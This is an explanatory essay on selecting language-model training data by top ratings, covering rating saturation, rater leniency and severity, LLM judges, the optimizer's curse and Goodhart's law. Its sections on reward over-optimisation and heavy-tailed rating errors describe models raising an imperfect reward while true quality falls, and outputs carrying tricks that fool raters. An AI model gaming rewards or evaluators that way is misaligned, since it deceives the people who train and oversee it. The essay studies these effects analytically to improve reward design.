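When the filter keeps 5% of outputs, the training examples are about two standard deviations better than the model's average output. When it keeps 90%, they are hardly better. If raters gave 7s as often as American patients give nurses the top mark for courtesy, the improvement would be 0.26 standard deviations. It would be 0.81 if they gave 7s 49% of the time, which is how often patients give the top mark for explaining side effects.

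Best-of-4 generates four outputs per prompt and always discards at least three of them. It gains 1.03 standard deviations on an unsaturated scale, but only 0.19 when 90% of outputs get the top score of 7. In that case, it does no better than discarding only the worst tenth of outputs.

Successful filtering also brings saturation closer. With error-free ratings and perfect imitation, one round of keeping only 7s would produce a model whose every output gets a 7. A second round with the same scale would keep everything and change nothing, even if the outputs still differed greatly in quality. Real ratings contain errors and real models imitate imperfectly, so the approach to that point is slower. (A rising share of 7s can also mean that raters' standards have fallen.)

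### What breaks the tie

When several outputs to one prompt share the top score, a developer who wants only one needs another way to choose. Exact ties are rare with reward models, which give finely graded scores, but common with human ratings, automatic checks and AI judges that award whole points. Reflection, for instance, kept at most three examples per task, so when more than three outputs earned the full reward, the choice among them had to depend on something else.

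Picking randomly among tied outputs adds no preference. Keeping all of them turns best-of-n into an absolute cut-off, which gives easy prompts extra weight. Any other way of breaking ties favors outputs with some particular property, and that preference has more influence as more outputs get the top score.

Suppose software breaks ties at the top score by picking the longest output, and length is unrelated to quality. If 10% of outputs get a 7, the chosen outputs are on average 0.03 standard deviations longer than the model's usual ones. At 50% they are 0.49 standard deviations longer, and at 90% they are 0.95 longer but only 0.19 better. At that point the procedure mainly selects for length, although no rater has expressed a preference for it. Breaking ties with a reward model would likewise select for whatever that model scores highly. If the developer asks people to compare the tied outputs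 directly, the choice depends on human judgement again, but this takes more human work.

### When the ranking at the top is wrong

Ties among the top outputs stop a model from improving further, and ranking those outputs wrongly can undo improvements it has already made. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this second problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trained too hard against an imperfect reward can keep raising its score while its real quality falls. This is called reward over-optimisation.

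Their theorem starts from the RLHF solution, in which training multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β). Here r is the imperfect reward, and a smaller β means that training departs further from the starting model. They put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an output at 0.8 is better than 80% of the starting model's outputs. A function f turns true quality into reward. It may scramble the order of outputs, but the rewards must still spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true quality after training is then

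∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / [β × (e^(1/β) − 1)],

where u is a reward and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the outputs that receive it. The factor e^(u/β) gives far more weight to outputs with high rewards. At β = 0.1, an output with reward 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with reward 0. The distance between the trained model and the starting model, measured by KL divergence, depends only on β and not on f, so a wrong ranking moves the model just as far as a correct one.

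We can see what the weighting does by applying the formula to two faulty rewards. One reverses the ranking of the worse half of outputs, and the other reverses that of the better half. The starting model has an average quality of 0.50.

| β | KL divergence | Correct order | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
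| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

A reward's mistakes about bad outputs soon stop mattering because the trained model rarely produces such outputs. If the reward reverses the ranking of the better half of outputs, quality rises at first and then falls almost back to where it began. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly gives nearly the best possible result at moderate divergence, even if it misjudges everything below. Ranking the top 40% correctly gives a nearly optimal result across the whole range of divergence.

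The theorem doesn't directly cover a saturated scale, because it assumes rewards are evenly spread and so cannot tie. If a reward gave every output in the better half the same maximum score, harder training would raise average quality to 0.75, the average of that half. Saturation alone would then stop quality from improving further, but wouldn't lower it. The theorem also assumes that two equally good outputs always receive the same reward, which rules out a reward model that prefers the longer of the two. It shows where errors do the most damage, but not what kinds of error real rewards contain.

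To separate excellent answers from very good ones, Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt and weighted from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. These rubrics saturate easily because two strong answers may meet all the same criteria. To address this, the researchers score a pool of answers with the current rubric, use a language model to identify what distinguishes the top two, add that difference to the rubric, and repeat the process. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric gained a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did.

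The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with reinforcement learning, using different versions of these rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of a stronger version, Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
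| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The great answers in the single pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the good ones from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Supervised fine-tuning on two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt reached 35.9%, 25.8% and 26.0%. On general and health prompts, this fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning (RL) with the unrefined rubric but not RL with the most refined one.

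In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, models trained with unrefined or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while repeated refinement with varied answers delayed the decline until late in training. Refinement also made the rubrics agree more often with GPT-4.1's preferences. Between the first and the most refined version, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker responses and from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of stronger ones. Agreement could fall below half partly because ties count as errors, but even the best rubrics had trouble telling good answers apart.

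Using GPT-4.1 as both rubric writer and judge was deliberate, so that the reward and the evaluation would reflect the same preferences. The win rates therefore measure how well outputs match one model's preferences. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, provides a more independent check on the health results. The score on it rose from 0.300 with the unrefined rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one.

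## Whose ratings decide what passes?

Two people who agree about which answers are better can still disagree about how many deserve a 7. Leniency is a rater's stable tendency to give higher ratings than others give the same work, and severity is the tendency to give lower ones. Averaging over many raters partly cancels out these differences, but when each output has only one rating, a single person's 7 is enough to put it into the training data.

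### The Rasch model

Researchers in education separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of whoever marked it with the many-facet Rasch model. Li, Wang and Xie (2020), in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, set out the standard version. For a single question it reads

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − τₖ − ρ,

where P(k) is the chance that a rater gives the score k, θ is the quality of the work, τₖ is the threshold for getting a k instead of a k − 1, and ρ is the rater's severity. The unit is the logit, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same equation to ratings of text summaries, with an extra term for the aspect that the rater is judging, since high scores are harder to get on some aspects than on others.

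Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 gives an output a 7 as often as a 6. A rater with a severity of −1 gives it 2.7 times as many 7s as 6s, and a rater with a severity of 1 does the reverse. Severity applies at every step of the scale, so one logit of leniency multiplies the odds of a 7 over a 5 by 7.4.

### Two raters and one filter

In an example with invented numbers, half of 2,000 outputs are good and half are poor. Two raters each get a random half, and the developer keeps every output rated 7.

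| | Good outputs rated 7 | Poor outputs rated 7 | Kept | Good share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 110 | 91% |
| Lenient rater | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 700 | 57% |
| Together | 500 of 1,000 | 310 of 1,000 | 810 | 62% |

The lenient rater supplies 86% of the training data, although a 7 from that rater only raises the chance that an output is good from 50% to 57%. Even the outputs the strict rater rejected were good 45% of the time. A rater's share of the retained data is proportional to the number of outputs they rate multiplied by the fraction they give a 7, so filtering for 7s over-represents the most lenient raters and their tastes. If the lenient rater likes jokes, that preference affects 86% of the examples.

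This lenient rater is both generous and undiscerning. Applying the Rasch model to two outcomes, a 7 or anything lower, puts good and poor outputs 2.5 logits apart for the strict rater but only 1.0 apart for the lenient one. The model assumes this distance is the same for every rater. Leniency would lower the quality of the retained data even if the lenient rater were as discerning as the strict one. If the lenient rater still gave 7s to 80% of good outputs but separated good from poor by 2.5 logits, about 25% of poor outputs would get a 7. The lenient rater would then supply 83% of the retained data, and 79% of all retained data would be good, compared with 91% of the outputs the strict rater gave a 7.

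Rankings avoid the problem of some raters being more lenient than others, because each rater's severity applies equally to all the outputs they rank and cancels out. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model on rankings, which protected it from differences in leniency in a way that FeedME's cut-off of 7/7 did not.

### How much raters differ

Lewis, Chen and Newman (2021), in *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection*, studied how trainee doctors at a children's hospital rated colleagues who wanted to become chief resident. In 2016, 55 trainees rated six candidates on 22 questions, using a scale from 1 ("very poor") to 6 ("excellent"). The raters' severity ranged from −2.17 logits for the most lenient to 2.26 for the strictest. If a rater at zero were equally likely to give a candidate "excellent" or "very good", the most lenient rater, choosing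 between those two, would pick "excellent" 90% of the time and the strictest 9%. The range was wider the previous year, from about −4 to 3.41 among 40 raters.

Five of the 55 raters in 2016 gave only 6s, the top mark, so a filter that kept only 6s would have accepted everything they rated. About 57% of all answers were 6s. If every rater answered equally often, these five made up 9% of the panel and gave 16% of the 6s. The range of −2.17 to 2.26 evidently leaves them out, since a chart in the paper places them near −3.

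Differences between raters can be larger than differences between the people they rate. In a study by Dexter, Vasilopoulos and Fahy (2025), *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability*, 85 trainees at the University of Florida filled in 3,302 evaluations of 108 anaesthesiologists, each with 11 questions scored from 1 to 5. In 58% of the evaluations, every answer was a 5. Differences between the trainees accounted for 40% of the variation in average scores, and differences between the anaesthesiologists for 22%. The paper also cites a Toronto study in which senior doctors judged whether trainees were ready to be trusted with a task. The variance among those doctors, measured in logits, was about five times the variance among the trainees.

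The same thing can happen when people rate language models. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked eight models to summarise the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every output for 290 sentences from 1 to 5, and their averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The rater accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, the sentence for 18.8% and the model for 0.7%. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases. One rater gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for more. Choosing emojis is unusually subjective, so these figures probably exaggerate how much people differ over tasks such as answering factual questions.

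Some of the difference comes from temperament. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, had 72 Hong Kong estate agents rate colleagues from 1 to 5 on how often they showed 16 kinds of good customer service. They measured each rater's leniency as that person's ratings minus the average that others gave the same colleagues. Leniency ranged from −0.74 to 0.89 points and correlated modestly with extroversion (0.31), agreeableness (0.24) and conscientiousness (0.24). No personality trait predicted leniency in a regression that included all five traits, gender and rank, though a separate analysis of the ratings themselves did find effects of extroversion and conscientiousness.

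More tellingly for paid raters, these differences appeared even though the agents knew that colleagues would see only anonymous averages and that the ratings would not affect anyone's pay. Agents who rated others generously also tended to rate themselves generously, with a correlation of 0.55. The study cannot show whether the agents were too lenient as a group, because the measure compares them only with one another.

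Training raters may narrow the gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a set of English school essays as a benchmark, and the scores two trained human markers gave those essays differed on average by only about 1% of the scale. Trainee doctors and estate agents are not professional markers, and a developer that trains its raters carefully may see much smaller differences than these studies found.

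### When everyone's standards fall

Raters can also become more lenient as a group. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online market for remote work. Employers rated workers from 1 to 5 on six aspects at the end of each contract, and the platform combined these ratings into one public score. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

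The work may have gotten better, since workers gain experience, weak ones leave, and platforms learn to match people with suitable jobs. To separate better work from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were.

In April 2013 a hiring platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire a worker again, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% of public scores were three stars or lower. Of the employers who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars, and more than half of those gave a perfect or nearly perfect score. Hardly anyone praised a worker in private and gave a bad score in public. In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to a rating from 0 to 10. Over the following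 months, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly, so better work does not easily explain the rise.

The private ratings covered only a short period, and most of the rise in public scores had happened earlier, so the researchers turned to the comments that employers wrote alongside their scores. They trained a program on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of the data to predict the score from the comment, then applied it to all the later comments. If employers had become happier, their comments should have become more positive, and the predicted scores should have risen as fast as the real ones. The real average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. On this estimate, lower standards account for 68% of the rise.

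Other methods gave lower figures. When the researchers trained the program on 10,555 comments from a later period, they put the share at 57%. They also compared the scores attached to identical sentences, such as "would hire again", in 2008 and 2015. The scores were 0.11 stars higher in 2015, about half of the overall rise between those years. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at 35–45%. The figure depends on the method, but every version attributes a large part of the rise to lower standards. All these estimates would be too low if standards for written praise had fallen as well.

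Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by what a bad rating costs the person who gives it. In their model, an employer who has had a bad experience hides it if

b ≤ c × Δw,

where b is the benefit of being honest, Δw is the pay that the worker loses because of a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss that comes back to the employer as complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. They add that as perfect scores become normal, a middling score looks worse and does the worker more harm, so employers become less willing to give it. This second step is plausible, but the equations don't capture it. The formal model has only two scores, good and bad, and the pay gap between them narrows as more employers hide bad experiences, because a good rating then tells future employers less. The researchers nevertheless derive a gradual rise from the model. If every employer starts out honest, some begin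 to hide bad experiences after the first round, fewer join them in each later round, and ratings level off. Scores on the labour market followed a similar path, rising fastest in 2007 and more slowly afterwards.

A policy change let the researchers test whether employers rate differently when a low rating has consequences. In March 2015 the platform began publishing workers' average private ratings, updating each average only after five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which. Private ratings started to rise, but the scores predicted from employers' comments did not. The gap widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale and was still growing when the data ended. Anonymity had made retaliation difficult, so the researchers suspect that many employers did not want to harm the worker.

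### Do paid raters have the same reasons?

A contractor who scores a language model's answers doesn't have to worry about hurting a worker or angering a seller. If giving a bad rating has no downside for the rater (c = 0), the model of Filippas and colleagues predicts honest ratings whenever honesty brings any benefit. They also predicted that ratings would not inflate when people rate products instead of other people, and cited film review sites and similar sites as evidence.

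Wine ratings contradict that prediction. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, analysed more than five million English-language reviews on Vivino, a wine marketplace where users rate bottles from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, but the ratings that a program predicted from the text of the reviews stayed flat. Reviewers with many followers, whom the researchers counted as experts, raised their scores about as much as everyone else. The rise is small compared with the rise on the labour market. Some of it could also come from the sample, which contained only the hundred most recent reviews of each wine. The older reviews must therefore come disproportionately from less popular wines, which other research has found score lower on Vivino. The data still suggest that raters' standards can slip when there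 is no worker to feel sorry for.

Cheng and colleagues list eight older explanations for lenient ratings at work. Several depend on a relationship with the person rated, such as wanting to be liked or hoping to promote one's own staff, and should matter little to someone rating anonymous text. Others could still apply, such as a cultural habit of approving rather than disapproving. Another is the belief that anyone who deserved a bad rating has already been dismissed. Similarly, people rating model outputs might assume that a developer would only show them outputs from a competent model.

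Paid raters may also have reasons to avoid low ratings that employers on a labour market do not. If a developer requires a written explanation for every score below 7, a low rating means unpaid or hurried work, so c is no longer zero in practice. Checking ratings against other people's could raise b, the benefit of honesty, but it rewards leniency if most of those people are lenient. The main cause of rating inflation on the labour market is largely absent for paid raters, but a developer could recreate it by how it manages them. Users who rate a chatbot have different reasons for their ratings. Filippas and colleagues found that dissatisfied employers were more likely to leave no public rating, and the same kind of selection affects users' likes.

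### Correcting for severity

If a developer knows how severe each rater is, it can filter on estimated quality instead of the raw score. It fits the Rasch model to all the ratings to estimate each output's quality, θ, and keeps the outputs with the highest estimates. An output rated 6 by a strict rater can then rank above one rated 7 by a lenient rater.

Dexter and colleagues show how much adjusting for raters' leniency can matter. They reduced each evaluation to whether all 11 answers were 5s, which is the same information a top-score filter uses. Their statistical model then estimated how good each anaesthesiologist was, allowing for how readily each trainee gave perfect evaluations. It identified 7 of the 108 anaesthesiologists as significantly below average and 17 as significantly above. Comparing unadjusted averages on the original scale identified none. The two analyses also differed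 in their scoring, so the adjustment may not explain the whole improvement.

In the chief-resident survey, by contrast, adjusting for rater severity left the ranking of candidates almost identical to the ranking by raw averages, even though raters differed in severity by more than four logits. Each candidate had hundreds of answers from a large panel, so lenient and strict raters largely balanced out. Correcting for severity matters most when each piece of work has few ratings, as is usual for a model's outputs.

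Few ratings also make the correction harder. If every rater sees different outputs, a low average may mean a strict rater or a bad batch. Random assignment helps, because large random batches should be about equally good. Without it, the developer needs several people to rate some of the same outputs. Li and colleagues tested such designs in simulations with 10 raters and 500 people to rate. In one, three raters judged each person, and the groups of raters overlapped so that the model could compare all ten. The model recovered the raters' severities and other settings reasonably well, though less accurately than when every rater judged everyone.

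When raters are assigned far from randomly, scores become biased as well as noisy. At the University of Iowa, where staff schedules paired particular raters with particular colleagues, Dexter and colleagues report that unadjusted scores hid real differences and made some average people look unusually good or bad. Similarly, if a developer's programming prompts all went to strict raters and its poetry prompts to lenient ones, the filter would keep more poetry even if the model was equally good at both.

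The Rasch model also assumes that a rater's severity never changes, but people get tired and revise their standards as they see more outputs. Li and colleagues describe a version that adds a random fluctuation to ρ for each piece of work, which allows for inconsistency but not for a steady decline in standards. A developer could detect such a decline by mixing outputs with known ratings into each batch. Correcting for severity also does not correct for poor discernment. If the lenient rater in the two-rater example can barely tell good outputs from poor ones, subtracting a constant from that rater's scores leaves the outputs in the same unreliable order.

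The ratings of someone who gives everything a 7 cannot be corrected, because they contain no information about which outputs are better and are compatible with any sufficiently low value of ρ. Dexter and colleagues' model excluded raters who gave only perfect evaluations or no perfect ones, leaving 73 of the original 85. A plain top-score filter would instead accept every output rated by someone who gives only perfect evaluations. In the two-rater example, discarding the lenient rater's 7s would raise the share of good outputs from 62% to 91%, but it would shrink the training set from 810 examples to 110.

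### Language models as raters

Language models used as judges differ in severity, as human raters do. Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The correlations between the models' scores and human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A developer that kept every essay above a fixed score would get very different training sets from those two models, despite their similar correlations with human scores.

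Severity also changed when companies updated their models. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version, the average score shifted, by up to 133 points. If a developer upgrades its judge between rounds of filtering and keeps the same cut-off, the retention rate can jump without any change in the outputs.

Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of essays a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Each judge still had its own disagreements with the human markers about particular essays, which shifting the whole scale cannot fix. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more consistent but did not remove that judge's bias.

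Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared model raters with people. They took 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, from a collection in which people had answered ten questions about how hateful a comment was. A Rasch model fitted to the human answers fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question. Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine language models answer the same questions and estimated each model's severity on that human scale.

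All nine models were less severe than the median person. In this study, though, a higher score means more hateful, so a less severe model was quicker to find a comment hateful. The result therefore doesn't show that model judges give 7s too easily. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

The models' standards also depended on the question. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their ratings as a whole predicted, but were generally more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful categories. For one of the four, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful category over the one below it were 1.84 times as high in the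 original order as in the reversed order. A developer who calibrates a model judge on one set of questions therefore has to check it again after rewording or reordering them.

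## Does a top-score cut-off pick excellence, safety or luck?

An output may get a 7 because it is outstanding, because the rater noticed nothing wrong with it, or because it reached a generous rater on a good day. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but further ratings can help. An outstanding output should impress other raters too, a more careful rater may find a mistake the first one missed, and a lucky output will usually score lower the next time.

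### Outputs that divide raters

In an example with invented numbers, 40% of raters give output P a 7 and the rest give it a 3. Output T gets a 7 from 30% of raters and a 6 from the rest. T has the higher mean, 6.3 against 4.6, but if each output gets one rating and only 7s are kept, P passes more often. The table compares this rule with others. The last column is P's share of the retained data if the model produces P and T equally often.

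| Rule | P passes | T passes | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, which must be 7 | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Three ratings, all of which must be 7 | 6.4% | 2.7% | 70% |
| Three ratings with a mean of at least 6.5 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 23% |
| Three ratings with a mean of at least 6 | 6.4% | 100% | 6% |
| One rating, which must be at least 6 | 40% | 100% | 29% |

Requiring three independent 7s favours P even more, because each rater multiplies P's advantage by 4/3. Averaging three ratings reverses the preference. A single 3 limits the mean to 5.67, whereas T never averages less than 6. This works only with a cut-off below 7, since three ratings average 7 only if all of them are 7s. Accepting 6s from a single rater already halves P's share. The filter favours P because its cut-off is at the top of the scale, so it rejects a 6 just as it rejects a 3.

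Whether that is a mistake depends on why raters gave P a 3. A developer might accept P if it is a joke that 40% of people love but most people don't find funny. If P is medical advice that 60% of raters recognise as dangerous, the raters who gave it a 7 were wrong.

People who rate language model responses often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately, and in MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. Leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only slight differences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, raters on both sides called their choice significantly better.

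The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labelled each disagreement with at least one cause. Length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, and formatting to 32% and 20%. Errors in the responses contributed to only 24% and 14%. Most disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste, so outputs like P may be common. But the data cover pairs of responses, so they don't show how often a single response gets both very high and very low scores. Replacing people with a reward model doesn't remove the problem, since standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people were split as when they agreed.

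Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose a measure of how far raters divide into opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. It runs from 0 to 1. Counting 1 to 3 as low and 5 to 7 as high, P scores 0.8 and T scores 0. Zhang and Çöltekin worked with ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic comments, and trained models to predict from a comment's text how much its raters would disagree. The predictions correlated with the actual variance at only 0.29 to 0.45, and the models often underestimated how divided people were over the most divisive comments. A developer who wants to find outputs like P will probably have to pay for more ratings.

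### Mistakes that raters miss

Requiring several 7s works much better when raters disagree because some of them overlooked a mistake. Suppose that 30% of answers contain a factual error, and that each rater has a 60% chance of spotting it and withholding the 7. Sound answers, and faulty ones whose error the rater misses, have a 50% chance of getting a 7. Requiring one 7 then reduces the share of faulty answers to 15%, and requiring three reduces it to 3%. The rule that raises P's share of the data therefore also protects well against careless rating.

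This calculation assumes that each rater has an independent chance of noticing an error. If every rater misses the same 40% of errors, faulty answers stay at 15% of the retained data however many people rate them. Raters could easily all miss a confident false claim about an obscure subject.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a similar idea with reward models in place of people. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of them deliberately mislabelled, and used the models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. A much larger reward model then scored the picks. When the researchers ranked answers by the mean of the five scores, choosing from larger batches eventually made the picks worse. Ranking by the lowest of the five scores avoided this, since one model that scores an answer too highly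 can raise the mean but not the minimum.

A developer who ranked outputs by their lowest score would choose T, because the lowest of three ratings averages 6.0 for T and 3.3 for P. Requiring the top score of 7 from every rater would again favour P.

### Luck and the second rating

Suppose that each rating is the output's true quality plus an error unrelated to it, and that both follow a normal distribution. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality. The best estimate of an output's quality is then

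average + r × (rating − average),

so a rating far above the average should raise our opinion of an output by only a fraction r of the difference. If the filter keeps a share a of outputs, their average quality, in standard deviations of quality above the model's mean, is

√r × φ(z) / a.

This is √r times the gain that error-free ratings would give. The factor is √r rather than r because the gain is measured in standard deviations of quality, which are smaller than those of the ratings.

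For a filter that keeps the best-rated 5% of outputs, the gain falls from 2.06 standard deviations with error-free ratings to 1.46 when the reliability r is 0.5. In the study of anaesthesiologists rated by trainees, differences between the doctors accounted for 22% of the variation in scores. With r at 0.22, the gain would be 0.97. Averaging k independent ratings raises reliability to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three ratings per output would raise it from 0.22 to 0.46 and the gain to 1.40.

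Retained outputs therefore score lower on average when someone rates them again. If ratings average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.5, the best-rated 5% average about 71 the first time and 60 the second, which is still better than the model's usual output. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. It happens because the developer chose the outputs partly for errors that raised their scores, and a new rater's errors are as likely to lower scores as to raise them.

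Choosing the best of several options has the same effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of each option and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if no estimate is biased by itself, the estimate for the chosen option is on average too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. Then

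estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of B − value of B,

because A's estimate is at least as high as B's and its true value is no higher. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The notes also reproduce Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which all options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors. The winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If a model writes four equally good answers, best-of-4 selects nothing but luck. Real differences in quality make the overestimate smaller, as do errors that all the options share, which cancel out like one rater's leniency in a ranking. With three options spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, it is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option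 73% of the time. (The original paper had 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, traced to an error in their simulation.)

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with prior expectations, which pulls high estimates back towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites another paper, published a year after theirs, that used the same kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If every output's rating is equally reliable, the correction lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the ranking, so the same outputs pass. It can change the ranking when some outputs have more ratings than others. Suppose that ratings average 5 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.3. A filter for 7s would then keep an output with one rating of 7, whose estimated quality is 5.6, and reject one with three ratings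 averaging 6.5, whose estimated quality is 5.8.

### Rare but very large errors

If rating errors are normally distributed, a stricter cut-off always selects better outputs, though the improvement is smaller than with perfect ratings. This can fail when a few errors are very large. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and raters judge 99% of outputs perfectly but overrate a random 1% by 10 points, perhaps because they contain a trick that fools people.

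| Cut-off | Share that passes | Mean quality of those that pass | Mean quality without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.64 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.39 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 4.23 |

At a cut-off of 1, the tricks hardly matter. At a cut-off of 3, only about one output in 740 passes on quality, while one in 100 passes because of a trick, so most of the retained outputs are no better than average.

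Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let V be true quality, X the error and V + X the score. The average quality of outputs that score at least t is

E[V | V + X ≥ t].

The theorem assumes that an output's quality, V, and the rating error, X, are independent, so knowing the quality doesn't help predict how badly raters will misjudge the output. If V has no upper limit and the error has a light tail, meaning that large errors become rare very quickly (as in a normal distribution), the average quality of outputs scoring above t grows without limit as t rises. If the error has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average returns to E[V], the average for unfiltered outputs, as t rises.

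A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition: as x grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x must approach twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. This means a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, so that tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

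*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into the paper, explains why the tail of the error matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. If quality and error are both normal, extreme values of either are so rare that an extreme score usually combines fairly high quality with a fairly lucky error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the same score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality.

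One commenter on the post objected that independence is implausible because a rater's error can depend on what a proposal contains. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well and still fall for one written to manipulate experts. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and they show with a counterexample that the light-tailed result depends on it. In the counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Only outputs within one standard deviation of the average get any error, which is also normally distributed but with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all outputs with extreme scores are middling ones that were overrated by chance, because raters never overrate the excellent ones. As the cut-off rises, average quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues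 say, because outputs at the top of the middling range need the least error to reach the cut-off. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops raising average quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the independence assumption. When quality and error are both normal and quality varies more than error, correlation between them changes how fast average quality rises with the cut-off, but it still rises without limit. Among the outputs that pass, though, the correlation between score and quality weakens as the cut-off rises. With independent errors and a reliability of 0.5, it falls from 0.71 among all outputs to 0.35 among the top-scoring 5%. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the worst outputs tend to get the largest errors in their favour, so raising the cut-off drives average quality towards its minimum, which is worse than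 choosing at random.

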